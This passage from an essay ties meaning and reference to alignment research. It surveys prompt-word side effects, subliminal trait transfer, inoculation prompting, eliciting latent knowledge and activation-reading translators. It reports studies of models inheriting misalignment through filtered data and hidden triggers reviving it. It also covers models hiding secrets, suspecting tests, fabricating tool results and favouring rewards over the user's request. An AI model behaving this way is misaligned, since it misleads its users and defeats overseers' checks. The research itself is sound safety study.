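These results don't show that the models had learned something like quus. A person who makes a mistake in a long sum still means plus, and a model may also have the right rule but fail to carry it out. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of longer numbers don't fully separate trouble with addition from trouble representing the numbers. Their tests are also finite, so by their own argument even a perfect score would not prove that a model had learned the rule. The tests can still find failures that direct questions miss. The exact scores matter less, since these open models are far weaker than the best current systems.

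Such a test would be harder to build for honesty. The researchers chose arithmetic because they could work out the right answer to any new problem independently. For honesty, people would have to judge each unfamiliar kind of summary, and a benchmark would contain only the judgments they had already made.

### A standard without a mechanism

Barman and colleagues observe that a community's practice can determine which answers are correct without revealing what ability produces them. Rhee (2026) makes a similar criticism of externalism in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. A history of use may connect a model's word "Paris" to the city, but it doesn't explain what inside the model allows that connection to guide its behaviour.

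The view's main limitation for alignment is that developers can use it to identify failures but not to prevent them. If the public meaning of "honest" rules out the executive's summary, they can say that a model that writes it has failed, but they still don't know how to train one that won't. Establishing that the model's words refer wouldn't help much, since Luke refers to Peano and is still wrong about him. Fenoglio concludes that alignment consists of designing constraints within human institutions, which remain responsible for what the systems do.

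The standard also has gaps. People can defer to doctors about "arthritis" and to tree experts about "beech", but no one has comparable authority on honesty. Usage may not have settled whether leaving out a rare side effect is dishonest, and then somebody has to decide.

Models could also change the standard. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that philosophers have focused on whether models acquire meaning from the community, leaving open how model outputs might change the community's use of words. If models wrote most summaries of drug trials and routinely called slanted ones honest, readers might gradually start using the word that way too. The summaries would then meet the public standard without having improved. Developers could prevent this by tying "honest" to how people used it on a particular date, but the specification would then also miss changes that people had good reasons to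 make, such as extending "person" to include slaves.

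## The case for writing for the model's own reading

After developers decide what "honest" should mean, they still have to get a model to write honest summaries, and they can't give it that meaning directly. A word in a prompt can affect the output only by changing the model's vectors, and a training document can affect later behaviour only by changing the model's weights.

So developers who want a certain behaviour have reason to use whatever text produces it in their model, even if people would find that text odd. A word's ordinary meaning is still a good first guess at its effect, because models learn from text in which people use words in ordinary ways. But developers can test that guess, and it is sometimes badly wrong. When Peters and Chin-Yee told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, its summaries overstated their sources more often.

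### A thesaurus of effects

Jones and colleagues built a tool, the thesaurus error detector or TED, to find phrases whose operational semantics would surprise people. It starts by turning the effect of each phrase into a vector. For "enthusiastic", the model first writes an article in response to a prompt such as "write an enthusiastic article about cats". TED then takes the plain prompt, "write an article about cats", and calculates how its vectors would have to change to make the enthusiastic article more likely:

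e(w) = ∇ₑ log P(o | x).

Here w is the phrase, x is the plain prompt, o is the enthusiastic article, and e is the vector of the first token the user typed. The gradient ∇ₑ measures how fast the log-probability of the article rises as each number in e increases. A small change to e in the direction of the gradient therefore does the most to make the plain prompt act like the enthusiastic one. TED averages this gradient over 100 prompts.

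Two phrases have similar effects if their vectors point the same way. TED measures this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. For Llama 3 8B, a pair counted as similar above 0.98 and as dissimilar below −0.5. The results form the model's thesaurus.

Ten people, recruited through a website for paid online tasks, supplied the judgments for a second thesaurus. They judged whether they would expect asking for one quality to produce more of another. Three annotators labelled each pair of qualities, and the researchers used a label only when all three agreed. To save money, the researchers showed them only the 1,260 of 27,084 pairs that the model's thesaurus had marked as similar or dissimilar.

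TED then looks for pairs of words that the model relates differently than people do. An *unexpected side effect* is a pair that acts alike in the model when people would not expect it to, such as "enthusiastic" and "dishonest". An *inadequate update* is the reverse, as when people expect a "thorough" text to be more "detailed" but the two requests push the model in different directions.

To check the predictions, the researchers had the models write texts with and without each phrase, and GPT-4 judged whether the phrase had the predicted effect. They also had the models edit their own answers to ethical questions, as Constitutional AI does. The baseline used only the annotators' expectations, without the model's thesaurus. The table gives the average percentage of tests in which the predicted effect appeared.

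| Model and task | Side effects, TED | Side effects, baseline | Inadequate updates, TED | Inadequate updates, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, writing | 79.7 | 48.1 | 28.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, editing | 85.6 | 43.2 | 61.5 | 14.1 |
| Mistral 7B, writing | 66.5 | 36.6 | 29.8 | 6.6 |
| Mistral 7B, editing | 71.0 | 44.0 | 30.4 | 10.9 |

The baseline's rates for side effects look high partly because a judge guessing between two texts would pick the predicted one about half the time. TED's advantage over the baseline is the better evidence that its vectors capture something real about the model.

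Some of the side effects involved phrases developers use. When Mistral edited its answers to promote the "value of freedom", a phrase from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, the answers became more "manipulative" 85% of the time.

The 97% figure for dishonesty in Llama 3's "enthusiastic" articles comes from the same kind of test. GPT-4 compared each enthusiastic text with a plain one and judged which was more dishonest, so the figure is the share of pairs in which it picked the enthusiastic text, not the share of enthusiastic texts that contained lies. In one pair, the plain article on the James Webb Space Telescope describes its launch and mission, while the enthusiastic one announces that the telescope has found water vapour on Mars, possibly a sign of life. GPT-4's judgments were a reasonable substitute for people's. On a sample of 200 comparisons, three annotators agreed with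 one another 75% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 97% of those cases.

Jones and colleagues suggest a remedy that fits the argument for choosing words by their effects on the model. A developer who wants lively articles could ask the same model for "energetic" ones, if that word produces lively writing without making the model dishonest.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on eight models, most of them newer, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers tested 13 style words often used in chatbot prompts, such as "friendly", "expert" and "caring", and had another model judge whether each word also changed the other 12 qualities. They kept the responses to similar lengths because a judge may rate a longer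 answer as more expert.

If a word had no effect on another quality, the judge would prefer the styled response 50% of the time. The actual rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and 56% of the pairs showed a statistically significant shift of at least ten points. The similarity of the two words, measured by a standard text-embedding model, explained only about 13% of the variation.

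This shows that words still have broad effects in newer models, but it is weaker evidence that models and people understand those words differently. Cho and colleagues compared the effects with an embedding model's similarity scores, not with people's expectations. Asking for a "friendly" reply made the reply less "professional" in six of the eight models, which wouldn't surprise many people.

Their attempts at repair are more troubling for anyone who hopes to fix a poorly chosen word by adding an instruction. Prompting, steering and two kinds of training often restored the quality that had suffered, but they commonly weakened the style the prompt had asked for, because the same choices of words and content produced both.

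Training for a style can also reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer responses. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering medical questions, and they more often agreed with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Standard tests of ability did not reveal the problem.

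### Lessons hidden in numbers

A person can at least see that a warm reply is warm, but in *subliminal learning*, training data passes on a trait that nobody can find in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was much more likely to say owls.

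In experiments with GPT-4.1, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This comparison rules out training on numbers alone as the cause of the preference.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher models to student models. One teacher, which misbehaved after training on insecure code, wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only the correct answers with harmless reasoning, but a student trained on them still became misaligned.

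Neither the researchers nor the language models they asked to check the data could find a subtle hint that the filters had missed. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano also changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no such effect on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the numbers had hinted at owls in the ordinary sense, they should have affected both models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting weights. The version of the study in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, slightly widens the condition for transfer, to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

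Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version shows why the content of the data doesn't matter. Suppose that some earlier training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is

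s = η Jᵀ J d,

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, we take the product of the two:

s · d = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whether the input is about owls or arithmetic. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different and its weights are far from the teacher's.

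### Why the numbers work

The simplified argument covers a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They recorded a model's internal vectors with and without a prompt like "You love cats" and took the average difference. With no prompt about cats, adding this difference to the model as a steering vector produced numbers that passed on the preference. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector, the numbers passed on almost none of the preference.

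Training on the numbers had shifted the student's own vectors in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. The method also predicted which preferences would transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested with Qwen2.5, including raccoons and giraffes, neither the steering vector nor the numbers ever made the model name the animal.

On this account, the cat vector makes a model talk about cats and also slightly changes which digits it writes. The effect on digits is an accident of that model's weights. A student with the same weights can best imitate the digits by learning the same vector, and the preference for cats comes with it. In another model, the vector for cats has different effects on digits, so that model learns nothing about cats from the digits.

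Other studies support parts of this account. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that researchers can recover a teacher's steering vector from the data precisely enough to describe the bias in words. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that adding the same kind of random noise to the weights of teachers and students increased transfer 2.7-fold in Gemma models and 1.8-fold in Llama models. This is expected if accidental features of the weights carry the trait. But it also found that students imitated a steering vector only when researchers had steered the teacher rather than prompted it, which conflicts with Blank and colleagues' explanation of the original experiment.

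The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a cheap and common training method. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small correction to it,

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where α sets the size of the correction and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. With a very low or very high rank, little or nothing transferred, and training all the weights in the ordinary way removed the effect. (OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for outside customers, so nobody knows whether this applies to the GPT results.)

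The effect of training on the numbers also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained under its default system prompt, which introduces it as Qwen, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under that prompt. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% before training.

These limits make subliminal learning less worrying in practice, but they support the argument that people can't judge training data just by reading it. The same list of numbers can give a model a preference for wolves or have no effect, depending on the model, the training method and a single introductory sentence. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, because most training data has a meaning that people can read, and its main effects usually follow from that meaning.

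### The same answers, a different lesson

*Inoculation prompting* is a more useful example because developers can control what the model learns from data they can read. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without a special prompt during training, the model learned both habits and carried them over to other subjects. The researchers then put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before each answer in training. When they removed it afterwards, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the training sentence was about capitals instead, the model wrote in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

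Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making one habit less surprising. In standard training, the push on the score of each correct token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary maths question, but 0.95 after being told that it always speaks Spanish. The push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so it keeps learning to use them.

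The same trick reduces *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure code during training, the model still learned to write insecure code, but it almost never misbehaved elsewhere once the sentence was removed. Adding the sentence worked better than leaving the data alone, even though a human reader would consider it a terrible instruction to give an assistant.

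A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on cheating, flattery, abusive replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the cheating experiment, the team trained a small model entirely on programs that cheated by passing one visible test and failing others. Training with two of the four prompts that asked for such cheating produced models that wrote correct programs more often than before training. The model apparently learned something about writing code from these programs without picking up the cheating.

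The ordinary meaning of the prompt matters. Sentences on unrelated subjects had little effect, and so did a near copy of a successful prompt that left out any mention of errors in the code. But changes that a person would barely notice also had large effects. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

Wichers and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure how strongly each candidate prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, then choose the strongest. In four tests, this measurement correlated with how well the prompt later worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, so the method could not rank them, although some still worked.

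Tan and colleagues also showed that a prompt can work through an association that exists only in the model. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever its prompt was "You are Bob", and then used that sentence as the inoculation. It worked about as well as telling the model that it spoke Spanish, though the sentence contains nothing about language. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well, and they couldn't explain why.

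### Effects nobody tested for

Developers who choose words by their effects can miss effects they don't measure. Inoculated models look safe under ordinary prompts, but Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back the misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, confirmed that harmless prompts, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, can act as triggers if they resemble the inoculation prompt. These failures were rarer, but still occurred, when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples with written reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

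Other training methods can leave the same kind of trap. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the model was told to format its answers like Python code.

The model's own representations are a better guide to these triggers than the wording is. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated two Qwen models with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence while training them on bad advice. The smaller model then misbehaved in 1.2% of its answers with no system prompt and in 48.1% with the original sentence. The researchers also tried many other prompts and recorded the model's internal vector just before it answered.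 The closer that vector was to the average vector from training, the more the prompt revived the behaviour.

For bad advice, this measure had a rank correlation with misbehaviour of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for the similarity of the prompts' texts. When the inoculated habit was writing in capitals, the internal measure's correlation was about 0.9 in both models, while that of text similarity was slightly negative, probably because a sentence forbidding capitals is worded much like one demanding them. These results are correlations in two related models, so they don't prove that the similar vectors cause the relapse.

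However, a model may respond to a prohibition as if it were a demand. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token, meaning roughly "quarantine", to mark the setting in which bad behaviour was acceptable. Telling the model it was *not* in quarantine often still brought out that behaviour, though the effect varied widely in strength between training runs. A developer who assumed that "not" would reverse the instruction could have made the model less safe.

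### Who decides that the effect is wrong?

These experiments all needed a standard from outside the model to find a failure. TED counts Llama 3's "enthusiastic" articles as a failure because annotators didn't expect the word to make a text dishonest. If the model's reading were the standard, those articles would be correct and there would be nothing to fix. Anyone who objects to the gap between a model's reading and a person's is assuming that the person's reading is the standard.

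Supporters can accept this, because they propose writing for the model's reading as a way to convey a standard of correctness that people can still set. In this form, the proposal is compatible with targeting human concepts or public meaning. It also gives the public-meaning view something it lacked, a way to get a model to meet its standard.

The division is harder to maintain when developers search through many phrases. Suppose they try 1,000 phrases and keep the one whose summaries a judge rates as most honest. That phrase may make summaries honest, or it may only make them sound honest to that judge. The more phrases they try, the more likely they are to find one that scores well because of the judge's mistakes. People would have to test the phrase on documents that weren't used in the search and check the new summaries against those documents.

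Text chosen for its effects on a model can also mislead the people who read it. An outside auditor who saw "You are a malicious, evil assistant" throughout a company's training data would reasonably suspect the company of building one. And if a developer used a word like "lack" because it made a model's answers shorter, a user who read the prompt wouldn't know why the word was there. Developers who write this way need to state separately, in ordinary language, what they want the model to do, and test whether the text produces that behavior.

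They would also have to repeat the tests for every new model. A sentence that gets honest summaries from one model may have a different effect on its successor, just as the teacher's numbers lost their effect on a student with different weights. Developers could keep the same ordinary description of what "honest" requires, but they would have to find new wording that gets the model to meet it.

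## The case for translating between the two

Developers could build a translator that answers people's questions by reading the model's representations, instead of rewording their instructions for every new model. The model would keep whatever concepts help it predict, and people would keep theirs. A user who doubted a claim in the model's summary could ask whether the model had represented that claim as false while writing it. The translator's answers would still be judged by what the user means by the question.

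### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates the locks, motors and other devices of a vault protecting a diamond. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos people would approve of.

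Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief play a recording to the camera and take the diamond. The predicted video would look fine, so people would approve the sequence. But the predictor could hardly forecast this video correctly unless its calculations somehow took the recording into account. Information that a model uses but doesn't output is its *latent knowledge*, and the report is about how to train a model to reveal it.

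The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can only label cases where they are sure what happened, so they would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers truthfully about cases that confuse them.

Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce. They assume the person and the predictor both reason with *Bayes nets*, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

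A *direct translator* finds the points that contain diamond and works out which of the person's locations they belong to. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to work out what a person would conclude from them.

On the easy cases, the person's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. When the thief plays a recording, though, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". An AI that searches for plans the human simulator approves of would be searching partly for ways to fool people.

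### Two remedies and their counterexamples

One remedy is to get better labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A human operator could run the vault, try to fool the observer, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the wrong answer in training, so the direct translator has an advantage.

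But the reporter could simulate a more thorough person, one who checks all 100 flaws. It would match the operator's labels without reading the predictor's knowledge of where the diamond is. It would fail when the AI found an attack that relied on something no person understands, such as an unknown way to corrupt a computer's memory. Teaching people more before they label the cases has a similar weakness, because the reporter could simulate the better-informed people.

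Developers could also penalise complicated reporters. For a small predictor, a direct translator is probably simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The simulator needs a model of how people reason about the whole scene.

A complexity penalty can fail when the predictor is very large. The human simulator's complexity depends on the person, so it stays about the same as the predictor grows, but the direct translator may have to connect "diamond" to the predictor's variables through more and more layers of physics. Suppose the human simulator always needs a million parameters, while the direct translator needs 100,000 for a small predictor and five million for a large one. The penalty then selects the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one.

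Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They found a counterexample to this too, but thought a clever choice of training cases might overcome it.

These counterexamples show that a remedy could fail, but they don't show that failure is likely. The report rejects any method if someone can describe a plausible predictor that defeats it, because it aims to find a method that succeeds however a model works internally. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that such a method exists.

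### Translating by way of the camera

Christiano has also described the two reporters with a pair of formulas. Let s be a possible history of the world in the person's model, s′ one in the AI's model, and ω the camera footage. After seeing the footage, the person has beliefs P(s | ω) and the AI has beliefs P′(s′ | ω). A map c translates the AI's histories into the person's terms, and Answer(q, ·) gives the answer to question q that follows from a set of beliefs in those terms. The two reporters then give

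direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))  
human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | ω)).

The human simulator has an implicit translation of its own. It takes a history in the AI's model, works out what footage O′(s′) that history would produce, and asks what a person would infer from it:

c\*(s′) = P(s | footage = O′(s′)).

Both maps translate a real diamond in the AI's model as a real diamond, but c translates a perfect fake as a fake, while c\* translates it as a real diamond. De Blanc's map between an agent's old and new models had the same trouble with fakes. Training may favour c\* because c\* requires only the two models and the footage they share, while c also requires a separate, possibly very complicated correspondence between the models' contents.

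Christiano looked for a property that c has and c\* lacks. One candidate is continuity. If one recording fools everyone and an almost identical one flickers, c translates both as tampering, whereas c\* jumps from "tampering" to "real diamond" as the flicker disappears. A rule against such jumps would favour c, but applying it requires knowing which histories in the AI's model are similar. The easy way to judge similarity is to compare the histories' footage, which brings back the original problem. Christiano did not find a way round this.

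### Activation oracles

Researchers have since trained language models to describe other models' *activations*, the vectors that a model computes as it processes text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about activations included in the prompt. Most of the roughly one million training examples had answers that the researchers could get from the text that produced the activations, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next.

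They then tested these *activation oracles* on models that had learned to hide something. Some models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On other models, which followed secret instructions written in code, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four kinds of test, although their training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

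This resembles the obvious approach in the vault example, since the researchers trained on questions with known answers and hoped for good answers to others. It has a similar flaw. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from them. Like the human simulator, such an oracle uses what an outside reader could see and may miss anything else the model represents.

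The same study found that the oracles often gave vague answers and confidently made things up when pressed for details. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of their free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes feeding activations from several layers to the oracle and training it on questions it can't answer by text inversion. The paper reports modest but significant reductions in vague and invented answers.

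### Explanations without labels

A newer method removes the person whose answers a reporter might learn to imitate. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* starts from the difficulty that nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate. The method therefore trains two models together. A *verbaliser* writes a description z of an activation h, and a *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared error

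‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs for three Claude models. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation among activations.

The descriptions could reveal things that a model had not written. In 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, they suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In seven of those ten tests, the model never mentioned such a suspicion. Anthropic now uses these descriptions when it examines models before release.

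The training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions, so the two models probably didn't develop a private code. False claims were a bigger problem. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details.

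One reason may be that the score compares each reconstruction with a single activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training does not require a description to rule out other accounts of that activation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that two descriptions can fit different sets of activations and still receive the same reward.

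For example, suppose an activation is a single number. Under one description, it is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Under another, it is 0 with probability 3/4, and 2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. The best reconstruction for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Lek and colleagues trained verbalisers on the whole range of activations that a description allows, which slowed the growth of false claims.

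Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested for latent knowledge more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore supplied information that the model had represented but couldn't report when asked.

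They also gave the model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations in those passages contained phrases like "mock license records". Someone checking whether a summary is honest would want this kind of evidence, but the results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare methods.

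All the abilities the researchers tracked improved during the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer. An extra reward for true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it for too long made them vague.

Bazzani and Mossing had the least success with questions about what a model would have done in other circumstances. When a model gave a wrong answer after a misleading hint, none of their improvements made the descriptions better at showing whether the hint caused the error. They suggest that activations may contain little information about this. If so, a translator would struggle to tell whether a summary flatters its reader, because that depends partly on what the model would have written for a reader with different opinions.

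### Is there one right translation?

A reporter may correctly answer every question with a known answer and still have the wrong translation. The table shows two candidate translations of "the diamond is present".

| Case | Diamond present | Camera shows diamond | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A guard moves it to another pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
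| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief plays a recording, then takes it | No | Yes | None |

Both translations fit the three labels, just as plus and quus both fit every sum in Kripke's example. A thousand more labels for similar cases would also fit both. A correct label for the last case would distinguish them, but a person watching the video would incorrectly label it "yes".

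Quine's linguist has a similar problem with "gavagai". Quine drew the stronger conclusion that several incompatible translations could fit everything speakers ever say and do, with no further fact to make one of them correct (the *indeterminacy of translation*). The vault is different because there is a fact about whether the diamond is there, and the translation that refers to the camera image gets that fact wrong in one case.

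Hilary Putnam's *model-theoretic argument* allows many more translations. Putnam pointed out that we can reassign the reference of every word in a language without changing which sentences are true. He had earlier used Twin Earth to argue that the world helps determine what words refer to.

For example, let "the diamond" refer to the guard's coffee cup and "the cup" refer to the diamond. Then adjust every description to match, so that "is in the vault" applies to the cup whenever the diamond is in the vault, and to the diamond whenever the cup is. "The diamond is in the vault" is now about the cup but true in exactly the same situations as before. The same swap works for every sentence, so a list of true sentences can't by itself determine what the words refer to.

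A common reply is that causes determine what a word refers to, since people learned the word "diamond" from diamonds and not from cups. Putnam answered that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. Defenders of the causal reply respond that the causes themselves fix the reference, however we describe them.

Alignment researchers have turned Putnam's argument into a problem for reporters. Suppose a reporter never lies. It assigns each human word to some part of the predictor's network and reports whatever follows from that assignment. An interpreter between two people can learn from corrections on both sides, but during training the reporter gets feedback only from the human teacher, and none from the predictor about what it represented. Training will therefore favour an assignment that makes the teacher's answers true, including the mistaken ones. The reporter could even predict what the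 teacher would say and then construct an assignment that makes it true. Requiring honest translation doesn't help unless something also constrains the assignment to follow the network's structure.

Developers could drop the teacher and look for a part of the model that behaves as truth should. One such method searches for a direction along which a claim and its denial get opposite, confident scores, but many features besides truth fit this description. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind on political claims in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Most of the methods detected whether a claim leaned left or right, even though the prompt asked whether it was true. No method reliably handled all three of the realistic difficulties the researchers posed.

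### A map that fits any network

The assignments in Putnam's argument only have to make the right sentences true. Researchers can apply a stricter test to neural networks, because they can change a network's activations and observe the effects. They can say that a network carries out a particular algorithm if changing part of its activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm.

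In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how much this shows. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task first records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. If we replace that record with one from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm outputs "Kristi" instead.

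To test a network for this algorithm, researchers choose an *alignment map* φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activations as a new set of variables. They choose some of those variables to represent the record of who is giving. They copy the values of these variables from the network's run on one sentence into its run on another, convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish running. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

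Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a map with perfect accuracy exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The order of the network's layers can match the order of the algorithm's steps.
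- The network gives correct answers on the task.

The map exists because every input produces distinct activations. A flexible enough map can use them to identify the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that lead to the required output. The network therefore need not have used the algorithm.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. On a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of inputs matched, their most flexible maps scored over 80% on small networks with random weights. On the task with names, they scored almost perfectly on random versions of the Pythia language models. The maps made these networks look as if they were following the algorithm, even though the networks had learned nothing.

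The theorem is a reason not to trust a translator just because it gives good answers. It covers maps trained on interventions, not activation oracles, but an oracle is also a large, flexible network that could supply its own answers rather than the model's.

### Narrowing the choice

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, which are much less able to solve the task themselves. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, while an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may solve part of the task themselves. They can also miss concepts that don't lie along a line, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that linear maps may overlook concepts a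 network represents, while unrestricted maps can find ones it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

Causal tests are more informative when researchers built the map for another purpose. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make swaps produce the predicted outputs, so a high score was partly a result of the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their reconstructor only to recover activations, then used it to change what a model did. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of a line that rhymes with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

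That edit might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", but another experiment makes this explanation less likely. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model give odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model was using, at least in a toy setting.

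Simplicity is more useful for comparing networks than for choosing a translation. Christiano and colleagues showed that the correct translation may be more complicated than an incorrect one, so choosing the simplest isn't safe. However, researchers can check whether a translator of limited complexity works on a trained network and fails on a random one. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, translators with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. This suggests that training had put something in the network that these simpler translators could detect.

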